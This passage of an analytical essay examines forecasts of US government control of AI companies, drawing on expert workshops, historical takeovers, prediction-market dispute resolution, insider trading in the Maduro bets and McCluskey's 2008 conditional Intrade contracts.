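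The consortium is the biggest uncertainty because its definition covers both Aschenbrenner's forced merger of the leading laboratories and a loose partnership of private firms. The contract would cover half of the 34% only if nearly two-thirds of the consortiums and every case in the third and fourth rows involved a takeover. The participants expected something milder. Four thought the government would avoid picking a winner and instead draw on expertise from across the industry, and one pointed out that a consortium might need only coordination and no public money. If a fifth of the consortiums and half of the government laboratories began with a takeover, the contract would cover about 9 percentage points.

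Those 9 points exclude cases where the government takes over a company after it has built AIR-10, or takes over one that never builds it, so they are not an estimate of the overall chance of nationalisation. Two participants thought a takeover was more likely after a training run had produced impressive results than during it. Kalshi's contract on operational control might cover more of the 34%, since the contract includes any AI "project". But Kalshi would have to decide whether a willing contractor had given up control.

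In an older Metaculus forecast, *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, 69 forecasters gave a median probability of 12% that this group will be part of a nationalised organisation. That is close to the workshop's figure for projects that clearly involve a takeover or a government laboratory. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.)

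Another Metaculus figure is harder to reconcile with the workshop's estimates. Anderson-Samways and Delaney report that Metaculus forecasters gave only a 13% chance that a "government project" would develop the first transformative AI. If those forecasters did not count private contractors or legal compulsion, the comparable workshop figure is 22%. The remaining gap may come from other differences in the questions, but the workshop may also have attracted people unusually inclined to expect government projects.

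### Counting past technologies

Participants saw historical data on 35 American innovations in five overlapping groups. The government had led 23% of historic AI developments, 40% of general-purpose technologies, 57% of technologies with both civilian and military uses, 63% of ambitious scientific projects and 78% of projects costing more than 0.1% of national income. A statistical tool that weighted the groups equally produced a 59% chance of a government-led AIR-10, with a range of 21% to 88%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates because of the data, but the average estimate was still far below 59%. Participants had good reason to discount that figure, because private companies already lead in AI and government laboratories are well behind in computing power and staff.

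A research fellow got a lower number from data that Anderson-Samways had collected earlier. The fellow counted 27.5 technologies that appeared between 1886 and 2023, and considered the US government in control of a technology if it could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. A technology with several developers could count as a fraction. By this count, the government controlled 7.7 of the 27.5 technologies, or 28%.

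Part of the difference comes from the choice of cases. The fellow's list includes nanotechnology and the Standard Model of particle physics, which Anderson-Samways and Delaney left out because neither was a purely American development. Such cases lower the share of cases that the US government controlled, but they are less relevant to a question that assumes an American developer.

The fellow also split the sample by period and by cost. The government controlled 35% of the technologies from the world wars and the Cold War, compared with 19% of those from peacetime. It controlled 38% of the most expensive projects, compared with 24% of the others. AI development is expensive and the United States sees China as a rival, so both splits seem to support a higher estimate. But there were only eight projects in the expensive group, and chance alone could easily produce differences of this size.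 Even the overall 28% is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 47%, assuming the cases are independent and the coding is right.

One reader disputed the fellow's scores of zero for the aeroplane and the decoding of the human genome, because Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman worked for the US government during the Second World War, and the government started and largely funded the Human Genome Project. The fellow replied that the Wright brothers invented the aeroplane and had no government ties at the time. The reader answered that, by that logic, AI could never be government-controlled either, because the inventors of neural networks had little government involvement. The fellow said that nobody knows which stage of AI development will be decisive, so a mixture of early and late stages is reasonable, though scoring each stage separately would be better.

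The reader has the stronger case on the aeroplane, because companies now build leading AI models in large, costly projects that resemble wartime aircraft production more than the Wrights' workshop. If both scores of zero were changed to one, the base rate would rise to 35% (9.7 out of 27.5). The base rate depends heavily on such choices, and the genome project was also classified inconsistently. The fellow scored it as private, the reader thought it was public, and Anderson-Samways and Delaney excluded it as international.

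### Counting past takeovers

One workshop participant noted that none of the 35 innovations involved nationalisation. When the US government wanted a new technology, it usually hired companies or brought several organisations together. Governments have taken over companies for other reasons, including war, bankruptcy and fear of losing an industry.

In December 1917 President Wilson took control of most US railways to relieve wartime congestion. The Treasury secretary ran them as a single system, while the owners kept their shares and received a guaranteed payment. The government returned the railways in 1920.

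General Motors was closer to the opposite. *Troubled Asset Relief Program*, a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor, says the Treasury received 60.8% of the new company after the 2009 bankruptcy. The Treasury also chose the first board, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors* (2014) notes. But President Obama told his car-industry task force to stay out of day-to-day decisions. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013, at a loss of $10.5 billion, according to Michigan Public's *GM is government motors no more* (2013). In 2009 the government also agreed to take about 36% of Citigroup, more than three times its later share of Intel, but did not run the bank.

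Jingye, the Chinese owner of British Steel, lost control of the company more than a year before it lost its shares. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026) found that ministers issued 17 instructions to the company in under ten months. To keep the furnaces running, the government's side barred Jingye's representatives from the site and blocked their access to the company's accounts. On 28 March 2025, officials had advised ministers that there was "no affordable solution", and the department said it then had no legal power to intervene. Parliament created that power in one day, 12 April. A forecaster who looked only at existing law would have far underestimated the chance of a takeover.

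The Dutch government took a weaker kind of control over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. On 30 September 2025 it issued an order under a 1952 law that had never been used before, because it feared that the chief executive was moving technology and assets abroad. The order let ministers block or reverse harmful company decisions while normal production continued, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Economic Affairs issued order against Nexperia over governance concerns*. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, describes it as a one-year freeze on changes to assets, intellectual property, business activities and staff. The government suspended the order on 19 November, after talks with China.

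| Case | Majority ownership | Control | Hard nationalisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US railways, 1917 | No | Ran the whole system | Yes |
| General Motors, 2009 | Yes | Chose the first board | Yes |
| Citigroup, 2009 | No | Little | No |
| British Steel, April 2025 | No | Directed the company | Yes |
| Nexperia, September 2025 | No | Could block or reverse decisions | No |

Only General Motors meets a test of majority ownership. The railways and British Steel meet a test of operational control, and perhaps General Motors does too. All three count as hard nationalisation, because either ownership or comprehensive control is enough. All five cases would meet a looser test of government influence. The OECD's exception for temporary control after a bankruptcy might exclude General Motors, although the government held shares for more than four years.

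It is also unclear who counts as the government in the Nexperia case. Separately from the minister's order, an Amsterdam court found reasons to doubt the company's management, and officials it appointed were still overseeing Nexperia in November 2026. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court let them look for buyers of a majority or minority stake and ordered the owner, Wingtech, not to interfere. Wingtech calls their plans "expropriation", which the officials deny. The Manifold question on control of OpenAI treats courts as part of the government. A contract on control of Nexperia that did the same might have to resolve Yes, even though the minister gave up his powers a year earlier.

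These five cases all involve intervention, so they cannot supply a base rate without a count of the companies that the government could have taken over but didn't. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US rescue programme of 2008–09 supported more than 700 institutions, and the government took ownership stakes in five large companies. That is a rate of about 0.7%. But if the comparison includes only the two carmakers that went bankrupt, General Motors and Chrysler, the government took a stake in both and a majority stake in one.

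The right comparison for an AI company depends on why the government would act. A laboratory that ran out of money would resemble General Motors, and one that a foreign buyer wanted would resemble Nexperia. In a war, the best precedent would be the railways, where the government took over nearly a whole industry at once. Counts of past takeovers are enough to refute claims that a takeover is unthinkable, but not to tell a 10% chance from a 30% one.

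### Experts compared with traders

Workshop forecasters can answer questions about 2035 without tying up money until then. On an exchange that paid no interest on positions, a Yes contract could trade at 27 cents in December 2026 even if no trader believed the event would happen, because betting against it would earn no more than a savings account paying 3.5% a year. That price is almost the same as the 28% probability that the workshop's forecasters gave.

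Experts can also answer questions that an exchange would struggle to settle, such as whether a system speeds up research tenfold. They can break an estimate into parts and explain it, whereas a trader who buys Yes at 40 cents leaves no record of whether she expects a consortium or a takeover.

The drawback of this freedom is that participants lose no money if they are wrong. Six of the eleven stayed anonymous, so most did not risk their public reputations either, and the outcome may not be known for a decade. But the incentives in a market as small as Kalshi's control contract are also weak. The workshop participants spent three hours on the question and may well have thought harder about it than the traders did.

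The small sample is a more serious problem, because the result depends on who attended. If there had been nine specialists and two forecasters, with each group's average unchanged, the figure would have been 38%. The organisers recruited partly through their own networks, and 15 of the 26 people they invited did not take part. An active market is open to anyone who thinks its price is wrong, including people no organiser would know to invite.

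Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite evidence that the best forecasters have been more accurate than subject experts on questions about the next year, which gives some reason to prefer the forecasters' 28% to the specialists' 40%. For longer periods, they found only two studies of workshops that used a similar method and one study of individual forecasters, which covered only slow-moving political trends. A sudden government takeover is a different kind of event from those trends, and the specialists know more about how the agencies involved make decisions.

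The workshop's participants also gave their estimate only once, in 2025, before the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic and before OpenAI's offer of shares became public. A market could have reacted to each event within hours, but a neglected one may not react at all, as the barely changed prices on Young's question show.

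## Disputed outcomes and informed traders: the Maduro markets of January 2026

Busy prediction markets can move before news breaks, whereas neglected ones hardly react to it. Axios' *Someone made a huge profit predicting Maduro's capture* (2026) reported that traders on Polymarket began to bid up a contract on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, late on Friday 2 January 2026. US special forces seized him in Caracas before dawn on Saturday, and President Trump announced the raid a few hours later. One account made more than $400,000, and prosecutors say it belonged to a soldier who had helped plan the operation. Other traders had bet on an invasion and were furious when Polymarket decided that the raid did not count as one.

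The outcome of a contract on government control of an AI company could also be disputed, because "control" is at least as vague as "invade". Some traders could have inside information, since a few officials and executives would know about a takeover in advance.

### Whether the raid was an invasion

Polymarket had several contracts on events in Venezuela, and the raid triggered only some of them. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* names two that paid out. Brow's *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as ‘No’* describes the contract that caused the dispute.

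| Contract | Did the raid make it pay Yes? |
|---|---|
| Maduro out of power | Yes |
| US forces in Venezuela | Yes |
| US invades Venezuela | No |

The invasion contract required a US offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", according to Quartz. Briefly's *War Profiteers Furious After Polymarket Refuses to Pay Out* notes that a "consensus of credible sources" was supposed to determine whether that had happened. Trump had said that the United States would "run" Venezuela, but he had also referred to talks with the Venezuelan government. In a note published after the raid, Polymarket concluded that his remark about running the country did not alone turn a mission to capture one man into an invasion. Benzinga's *Polymarket Traders Fume As Prediction Platform Refuses To Settle Bets* (2026) put the money tied up in the disputed contracts at about $10.7 million.

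The losing traders had a case. American soldiers had entered a foreign country and captured its president in a raid that killed 75 people. Trump's promise to run the country was direct evidence of an intention to control it. The rule also set no minimum size or duration, so a trader could argue that US forces controlled a "portion" of Venezuela while they held Maduro's compound. Some traders were also angry about the procedure, because the rules gave the decision to credible sources but Polymarket settled the point with its own note, which they attacked as a change to the rules.

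In Polymarket's defence, the rules already included the condition about control, and Polymarket warns traders to rely on a market's rules rather than its title. The troops left within hours, and Maduro's vice-president took over a government that still ran the country. An operation planned to last one night is weak evidence of an intention to hold territory. Polymarket's reading therefore fits the text better than its critics' reading. The procedural complaint is harder to answer, because traders had no way of knowing that the exchange would interpret the evidence itself.

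The Financial Times, quoted in Slashdot's *Polymarket Refuses To Pay Bets That US Would 'Invade' Venezuela*, changed the meaning of the ruling when it wrote that Polymarket would pay only if the US military took control of Venezuelan territory. The written rule depends on what the offensive was intended to achieve, so a failed attempt to occupy a port would have satisfied the rule but not the newspaper's version.

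A raid on an AI company would divide traders in the same way. Suppose federal agents entered a laboratory at night, copied its models, arrested its chief executive and left, and the president then announced that the government would run the company. Newspapers would report that the government had seized it. But if the remaining managers were still making the decisions the next morning, Kalshi could reasonably rule that the government had not taken "operational control". The Manifold question on control of OpenAI would probably pay Yes, because its author counts copying a company's technology as taking control.

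### How Polymarket's voters decide

When traders dispute an outcome on Polymarket, holders of the UMA token can end up deciding it. The Defiant (2026) followed each step of this process in a market on whether MicroStrategy, a large holder of bitcoin now called Strategy, would sell any of its bitcoin by 31 May 2026.

1. The company sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but did not disclose the sale until 1 June.
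2. Someone posted a bond and proposed that the answer was No.
3. Someone else posted a bond and challenged the proposal.
4. A new proposal, also No, drew another challenge.
5. The second challenge sent the question to UMA holders, whose votes count in proportion to their tokens.

While traders waited for the vote, Yes cost 12 cents and No cost 89. The company's filing was public by then, so traders were now forecasting how the voters would treat a sale made before the deadline but disclosed after it, rather than whether the company would sell bitcoin. The same question would arise if a government secretly took over an AI laboratory in December 2029 and journalists discovered it in January.

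UMA's voting system rewards agreement. Voters submit hidden votes and reveal them later, and those who disagree with the majority can lose a small part of their staked tokens. The designers reasoned that voters who can't coordinate will expect each other to choose the truth. This works well for obvious answers. When the answer is unclear, a voter who favours Yes but expects the others to choose No has a reason to vote No.

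More than 6,400 addresses took part in Polymarket disputes over three years, but nine of them accounted for about half the votes, according to BlockBeats (2026). These nine were on the winning side in almost every dispute. Nicole and Pogkas concluded in *Nine anonymous crypto whales gain control over Polymarket dispute outcomes worth billions* that the owners of these addresses can sway or determine the results of high-stakes bets.

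The winning record alone doesn't prove this, because any careful voter will nearly always win if most disputes have an obvious answer. The share of votes is stronger evidence. If the nine agreed with each other and 60% of the remaining votes went against them, their side would still have a 70% majority. Outsiders don't know whether they coordinate or whether the nine addresses belong to nine different people.

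A Wall Street Journal analysis found that the people who ruled on contested bets had often placed those bets themselves, according to Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. In an earlier market, into which traders had put $7 million, voters ruled that Ukraine had accepted Trump's proposed minerals deal, although Ukraine and the United States had reached no agreement. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that one large UMA holder cast a substantial number of the Yes votes. Polymarket admitted that the result went against its users' expectations but gave no refunds.

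Such votes are still rare. UMA holders settled about 230 Polymarket contracts in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier but still less than 1% of the total, according to Bloomberg figures in Outlook Money. Trading in those contracts came to more than $1 billion, an average of over $4 million each. A vague contract on a famous company is much more likely to end in a vote than one on a football score, so a trader who buys one on Polymarket should take the nine addresses into account.

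### How Kalshi decides

Kalshi's staff decide each outcome under the exchange's rulebook, without a vote. A trader who disagrees can complain to the CFTC or sue, but cannot force anyone outside the company to decide again. Decisions are quicker and more predictable than under a vote, and traders have a single body to blame. However, Kalshi has its own interests. The law professor Steve Vladeck notes in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (2026) that the company sometimes takes part in trades on its exchange.

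The rulebook also allows a result between Yes and No. In February 2026 the rapper Cardi B danced on stage during the Super Bowl half-time show, and traders disagreed about whether she had "performed". Kalshi called the outcome unclear and settled the contract at its last price, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. Later that month, air strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Kalshi's contract on whether he would leave office had a clause on death, so it paid the last price before he died instead of $1.

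A settlement of this kind would change what the control contract is worth. The trader from the earlier example saw a 15% chance of a clear takeover, a 35% chance of a borderline event and a 50% chance of neither. Suppose Kalshi settled every borderline event at the last price, and that price was still what she had paid. Her Yes contract would be worth 15 cents plus 35% of the price she paid, so she would break even at 0.15/0.65, or about 23 cents. She would enter the same forecast, 23%, on Metaculus if she expected its administrators to void all the borderline cases. A promise to settle unclear cases at the last price would therefore make Kalshi's price easier to compare with a forecasting poll's result.

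### Other outcomes that turned on a word or a source

In January 2025 a law banning TikTok took effect in the United States. The app shut itself down for American users late on 18 January and returned within a day, after Trump promised not to enforce the ban immediately. Polymarket's contract on a TikTok ban paid Yes, which annoyed No holders who were using the app again. The law was in force, though it had little practical effect. A contract on control of an AI company would face the same problem if the president signed a takeover order and a court suspended it the next day, or if Congress gave officials the power to direct a laboratory and they never used it.

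The exchange Intrade had a dispute in 2006 over a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile that left its airspace by the end of July. North Korea fired seven missiles into the Sea of Japan on 4 and 5 July. But the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which did not provide it in the form the rules demanded, so Intrade paid the No side even though hardly anyone doubted that the launches had happened. A contract on control of an AI laboratory that named the Pentagon as its only source would be worse, because the Pentagon might be secretly running the laboratory.

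Numerical tests can be as ambiguous as verbal ones. The headline test in Intrade's contract on a US depression in 2009 was a cumulative fall in gross domestic product of more than 10% over four quarters. US statisticians publish each quarter's change as an annual rate, which is the change that would result if that pace continued for a year. In the summer of 2009, the rates for the latest four quarters were −2.7%, −5.4%, −6.4% and −1.0%. They add up to −15.5%, which would pass the test, although the economy had shrunk by only about 4%. A trader who forecast the economy perfectly could still have lost money by misjudging which calculation Intrade would use. A contract on government control based on officials making "most major decisions" would have the same weakness unless its terms specified how to count those decisions.

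### The bets on Maduro's removal

The soldier charged over the Maduro bets is Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special forces master sergeant. According to the Justice Department, he began work on the operation around 8 December 2025, opened a Polymarket account around 26 December and placed about 13 bets, all on Yes. He staked about $33,034 and made a profit of $409,881.

These figures imply that he paid about 7 cents for each dollar he received, so he was buying at prices that reflected a low probability of the raid succeeding. The price did not rise much in response to his purchases until the final night, which was too late to be useful to the public.

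One of his alleged bets was on the contract about an invasion. If the indictment is right, he knew more about the operation than almost anyone else on Polymarket, yet he bet on a contract that the raid did not trigger. He could have known about the raid in advance without knowing whether it would count as an invasion under the contract's wording, which was the point in dispute.

Two days after the raid, Fortune (2026) reported that the newly created account had bet only on Maduro's exit and a US war with Venezuela. Prosecutors say Van Dyke moved most of his winnings to a foreign cryptocurrency vault, then asked Polymarket to delete his account, falsely claiming that he had lost access to his email. Polymarket told Fortune that it had found someone trading on classified information, alerted the Justice Department and cooperated with the investigation. It later promised more internal monitoring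 (ABC News, *After soldier allegedly wins $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture*, 2026).

Police arrested Van Dyke in April. The CFTC also sued him in its first insider-trading case over event contracts, according to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026). Cohen (2026) reported in *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster* that Van Dyke's criminal trial was due to open on 7 December 2026.

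### Whether insiders make markets better

Some people would let insiders trade, because prediction markets exist to gather information and insiders have the best information. Traders put the chance of a US stake in Anthropic at about 40% in early June 2026, although Anthropic had not discussed one with the White House. An Anthropic employee who knew this could have bought No at about 60 cents, and enough such purchases would have lowered the price of Yes a month before reporters learned that there had been no talks.

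The Maduro bets are weaker evidence for this view, because an insider earns more by hiding what he knows. He buys slowly and in small amounts to keep the price low until he has finished, so the public gets most of the information only when the secret is about to come out anyway.

Insiders also cost other traders money. Suppose the true chance of a takeover is 40%, and a market maker offers to buy and sell contracts at prices that let it break even. Insiders know the outcome and always pick the winning side, while everyone else buys and sells at random. To cover its losses to the insiders, the market maker has to sell to everyone at a higher price and buy at a lower one. The table shows how quickly the gap between the two prices grows.

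| Share of trades made by insiders | Price to sell Yes | Price to buy Yes | Average loss for an outsider who buys Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40¢ | 40¢ | 0¢ |
| 1% | 39.5¢ | 40.5¢ | 0.5¢ |
| 10% | 35¢ | 45¢ | 5¢ |
| 30% | 26¢ | 55¢ | 15¢ |

At 10%, an outsider who believes the chance is 43% has no reason to trade, so the price does not reflect what she knows. For a control contract, this effect would vary over time. In 2026 few people can know what a government will do in 2029, so insiders have little advantage. Their advantage would be large in the weeks before a takeover, when outsiders would be most likely to stop trading and readers would most want a reliable price.

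Informed traders can also reveal a secret when they move a market's price. Anyone who watched Polymarket on the night of 2 January, including Venezuelan officials, could have seen the odds of Maduro's removal climb. If a government planned a surprise takeover of an AI company, managers who saw the odds of a takeover suddenly jump could have time to send copies of their models abroad or ask a judge to intervene.

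The most serious objection is that a bet can change the decision. Holman warns in *Public Citizen Comment to CFTC on Regulating Prediction Markets* that people may manipulate events to enrich themselves. An official with a large Yes position would profit from recommending a takeover, and one with a No position would profit from delaying it past the deadline. The Kalshi control contract has traded too little for anyone to make a meaningful sum from it. But more trading is the usual remedy for an unreliable price, and enough trading to make the price accurate would also let officials make enough money to be tempted.

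Markets on government shareholdings already offer insiders better opportunities. An aide who knew in advance what Trump would say on 5 June about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic could have bought Polymarket's contracts at 23 cents and sold them at about 40, a 74% profit. There is no evidence that anyone did. OpenAI staff who knew about the company's offer to the White House had a similar advantage for more than a year.

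OpenAI bars employees from using confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets, and in February 2026 it fired an employee over such trades. Rules like this and Kalshi's ban on insiders protect outsiders, but they also remove the traders who could best correct the price. Such rules are easier to enforce on an exchange that knows its customers' names than on one where people trade through anonymous cryptocurrency wallets.

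### What the law allowed in December 2026

In 2010 Congress banned federal employees from using non-public information from their jobs to trade futures or swaps, and in 2012 it extended the ban to its own members and staff. A broader CFTC rule against fraud covers anyone, including company employees, who trades on information in breach of a duty to whoever gave it to them. The law on derivatives generally lets a business trade on its own plans, because farmers and oil companies need to hedge. An AI company that bet on its own nationalisation might therefore break Kalshi's rules without breaking the CFTC rule.

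The three charges against Van Dyke under commodities law could fail if event contracts are not swaps, though the wire fraud charge does not depend on this. US law defines a swap to include a payment that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that prosecutors consider contracts on Maduro's capture "inherently economic" and argue that they qualify even under the test of an appeals court that ruled against Kalshi. The court left the question for the trial, according to *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026). The takeover of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would have a more obvious economic consequence than most events, so an official who traded contracts on it would find it harder to argue that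 they were not swaps.

A new CFTC reporting rule will make it easier to find people who trade on inside information. From 29 January 2027, exchanges must collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). A House bill that Ritchie Torres introduced after the Maduro raid would bar officials with inside information from trading contracts on government policy.

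Separate rules govern which contracts an exchange may list. The CFTC's final rule of 4 December 2026 applies to contracts whose settlement depends on war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or unlawful activity. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the CFTC expects to find contracts that settle directly on war, terrorism or assassination contrary to the public interest in the overwhelming majority of cases. The CFTC must begin its 90-day review within 10 days of a listing, and the contract can stay listed if the review ends without an order. Adam Schiff's Senate bill, the DEATH BETS Act, would replace this discretion with a flat ban on contracts about war, terrorism, assassination and individual deaths.

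A contract on the invasion of Venezuela would fail almost any version of these tests. The contract on Maduro's removal is less obvious, but Meister, Silverman and colleagues (2026) explain in *CFTC Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Prediction Markets* that the CFTC's June draft treated a contract on a foreign leader leaving office as involving war unless its terms excluded war as a cause. The draft was more lenient with contracts that war merely affects, such as oil futures. By that reasoning, an exchange could list a contract on control of an AI company even if war was the most likely reason for a takeover.

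Unlawful activity is a more awkward category, because a government takeover could be illegal. The June draft suggested that the CFTC would probably prohibit contracts that settle on specific unlawful acts. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. A contract on control would presumably pay Yes on a similar seizure of an AI company. But most routes to a takeover are lawful, so the CFTC would be stretching its rule if it banned the contract for this reason.

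State gambling laws are a bigger threat to the exchanges. Kalshi argues that its contracts are swaps, which only the CFTC may regulate. The federal appeals court for New Jersey agreed in April 2026 (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*), but by November the appeals courts had split two to one. Judges in New York have sided with the state. In July, one refused to protect Kalshi from the state's gambling laws (PYMNTS, 2026, *Judge Rejects Kalshi Argument That CFTC Supersedes State Gambling Rules*). In November, another ruled that the sports contracts of a rival exchange, Novig, were not swaps (Tupikova, 2026, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*).

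Utah went further in October, charging Kalshi and its two founders with felonies a day after the CFTC sued to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against the company. The CFTC has also proposed adding event contracts to the definition of a swap (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia have asked the Supreme Court to take New Jersey's case (Tupikova, 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*).

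These cases are mostly about sport. A court could decide that a bet on a football match is not a swap and still accept that a contract on the nationalisation of OpenAI is one. The states could win without making policy contracts illegal, but their win would remove much of the business that pays for those contracts. About $6 billion of sports contracts traded in December 2025 alone, according to CFTC figures in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026). The 419 contracts traded on government control of an AI company would have earned Kalshi about $7 at its old fee of about 1.7 cents per contract.

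## The conditional policy contracts of 2008

A legislator deciding whether to vote for government control of an AI company has little use for a market's estimate of whether it will happen. She would rather know what is likely to follow, such as a serious accident or a slowdown in research. A conditional market can estimate this, because its price is the probability of one event given that another happens. In 2008 Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, sponsored real-money conditional contracts on US policy, and he later reported that most of them had worked badly.

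### Two ways to build a conditional contract

Suppose people want to know the risk of a major AI accident by the end of 2035 if the US government takes control of an AI company before 2030. The prices in this example are invented.

An exchange could offer a bet that it cancels if its condition is not met. For example, a trader might pay 15 cents for a contract. If the government does not take control before 2030, she gets her 15 cents back. If it does, the contract pays $1 if a major accident happens by the end of 2035 and nothing otherwise. She can win or lose money only if the government takes control, so a price of 15 cents implies a 15% risk of an accident in that case.

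Alternatively, the exchange could offer an ordinary contract that pays $1 only if the government takes control and a major accident happens. Readers then have to divide its price by the price of a contract on control alone, because P(accident given control) = P(control and accident) / P(control). If the joint contract costs 6 cents and the control contract costs 40 cents, the implied risk of an accident given control is 6/40, again 15%.

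*Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012) explains that the two designs are equivalent. A trader can build the cancellable bet by buying 100 joint contracts at 6 cents each and 15 No contracts on control at 60 cents each, for a total of $15. If there is no takeover, the No contracts pay $15, which refunds her. After a takeover, the joint contracts pay $100 if an accident follows, and otherwise she loses her $15.

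When one event can happen only if another does, dividing the first event's probability by the second's gives the conditional probability, so no joint contract is needed. The "hard, if soft" percentages for Young's questions were calculated this way. In *Studying the 2008 primaries with prediction markets*, Malhotra and Snowberg divided each candidate's chance of winning the presidency by their chance of winning the nomination, and found that the result barely changed after most primaries.

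### Six contracts on a presidential election

McCluskey announced his contracts in *Subsidized Intrade Contracts Conditional on Presidential Election* (2008). They traded on Intrade, the exchange that later had to interpret the 2009 depression contract. Four were joint contracts on the election and a later quantity. One pair used the increase in US government debt, and the other the number of US troops in Iraq on 30 June 2010. Each pair had one contract for a Democratic president and one for any other president, covering every election result.

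These contracts paid on a sliding scale. If the condition came true, the debt contract paid from 0 points for no increase to 100 points for an increase of $1 trillion or more, and the troops contract reached 100 points at 200,000 troops. Both paid nothing if the condition failed. Dividing a contract's price by the party's chance of winning the election therefore gave the expected debt increase or number of troops if that party won. If the Democrats had a 50% chance and their debt contract cost 40 points, the implied payout was 80 points, or an extra $800 billion of debt.

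The prices of the other two contracts could be read without division. One contract paid out if the price of oil futures moved in the same direction as the Democrats' odds between the Monday before the election and the Wednesday after it, and the other used the same rule for Treasury bond futures. A contract price above 50 suggested that traders expected a Democratic victory to raise the price of oil or bonds, and a price below 50 suggested the opposite.

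So that people could always trade, McCluskey ran an automated market maker based on a design by the economist Robin Hanson. On each debt and troops contract, it first offered to buy 115 contracts at 48.80 and sell 115 at 51.20, according to *Automated Market Maker for certain Intrade contracts* (2008). Whenever a trader accepted a whole offer, the program moved both prices one step. McCluskey could lose at most $7,906.25 on each of those four contracts and $5,187.76 on each of the other two, or about $42,000 in total. Intrade waived its fees.

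The opening prices were too high. Only one contract in each pair could pay anything, so pricing both near 50 made sense only if debt and troop numbers were certain to reach the maximum whoever won. One commenter estimated that McCluskey had given away more than $1,000 at the start.

### Implied values above the maximum

The table shows prices on 28 July 2008 from *Intrade's Conditional Prediction Markets* (2008), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Each price range runs from the highest bid to the lowest offer. The low end of each implied range is the lowest contract price divided by the highest election price, and the high end is the highest contract price divided by the lowest election price.

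| | Democrat wins | Anyone else wins |
|---|---|---|
| Election odds | 66.7 to 67.4 | 32.6 to 33.3 |
| Price of the debt contract | 51.2 to 53.7 | 34.4 to 36.5 |
| Implied increase in debt | $760bn to $805bn | $1.03tn to $1.12tn |
| Price of the troops contract | 41.3 to 43.8 | 32.1 to 34.3 |
| Implied troops in Iraq | 123,000 to 131,000 | 193,000 to 210,000 |

According to the post, these prices meant that traders expected much more debt and many more troops under a non-Democratic president. It called the concept "a rather spectacular success". McCluskey disagreed in the comments. The debt contract's price made sense only if the contract could pay more than its maximum of 100 points, which stood for $1 trillion. He took this as a clear sign that too few people were trading.

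The mistake let traders profit without risk. A trader could sell the non-Democratic debt contract at 34.4 and buy a contract on a non-Democratic victory at 33.3. If the Democrats won, both contracts would expire worthless and she would keep the 1.1-point difference. If they lost, she would receive 100 points and owe at most 100, so she would still keep at least 1.1 points. A commenter on McCluskey's *More on Presidential Decision Markets* (2008) told him that he was in effect paying people to bet on a Republican president.

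Such errors were common. In *Automated Market Maker Results* (2008), written a week after the election, McCluskey reported that the implied value of the non-Democratic debt contract had exceeded 100 about 48% of the time, and that of the non-Democratic troops contract 22% of the time. The two Democratic contracts stayed below 100. McCluskey attributed this partly to their prices being closer to the starting point of 50, so traders needed less money to keep them at a sensible level.

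He also checked whether the implied values moved with the election odds. Most changes in the odds had little to do with debt or Iraq, so he expected a correlation closer to 0 than to 1. The correlation was above 0.6 over most time intervals and often above 0.8, probably because traders neglected the joint contracts. If a joint contract stays at 30 points while the chance of a Republican victory falls from 40% to 33%, the implied value rises from 75 to 91 without any news about debt.

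The financial crisis was another test of the contracts, because a severe recession reduces tax revenue and raises welfare spending under any president. Both implied debt figures should therefore have risen that autumn, but McCluskey saw no rise. He concluded that the four contracts had provided no valuable information about the effects of the election.

The blogger Mike Linksvayer had taken a more favourable view in his *Archive for November, 2008*. The debt and troops contracts seemed informative to him because they had consistently implied less debt and fewer troops under a Democrat, except briefly in early September. John McCain's odds had surged then after the Republican convention, and Linksvayer suspected the joint prices had been slow to adjust.

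That explanation undermines his conclusion. If slow-moving prices could reverse the comparison in September, they could also have produced it during the rest of the year. The non-Democratic contracts started near 50 and should have traded far lower, because a Republican victory was less likely. If traders didn't push them down far enough, dividing their prices by the small chance of a Republican victory would make a Republican president look expensive, whatever traders believed about his policies.

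Government debt rose by about $1.2 trillion in the year to September 2011, the period the contracts covered, so the Democratic contract's July estimate was much too low. But nobody can find out how much debt McCain would have added as president, so the outcome doesn't show which candidate would have added more.

### Why the prices went wrong

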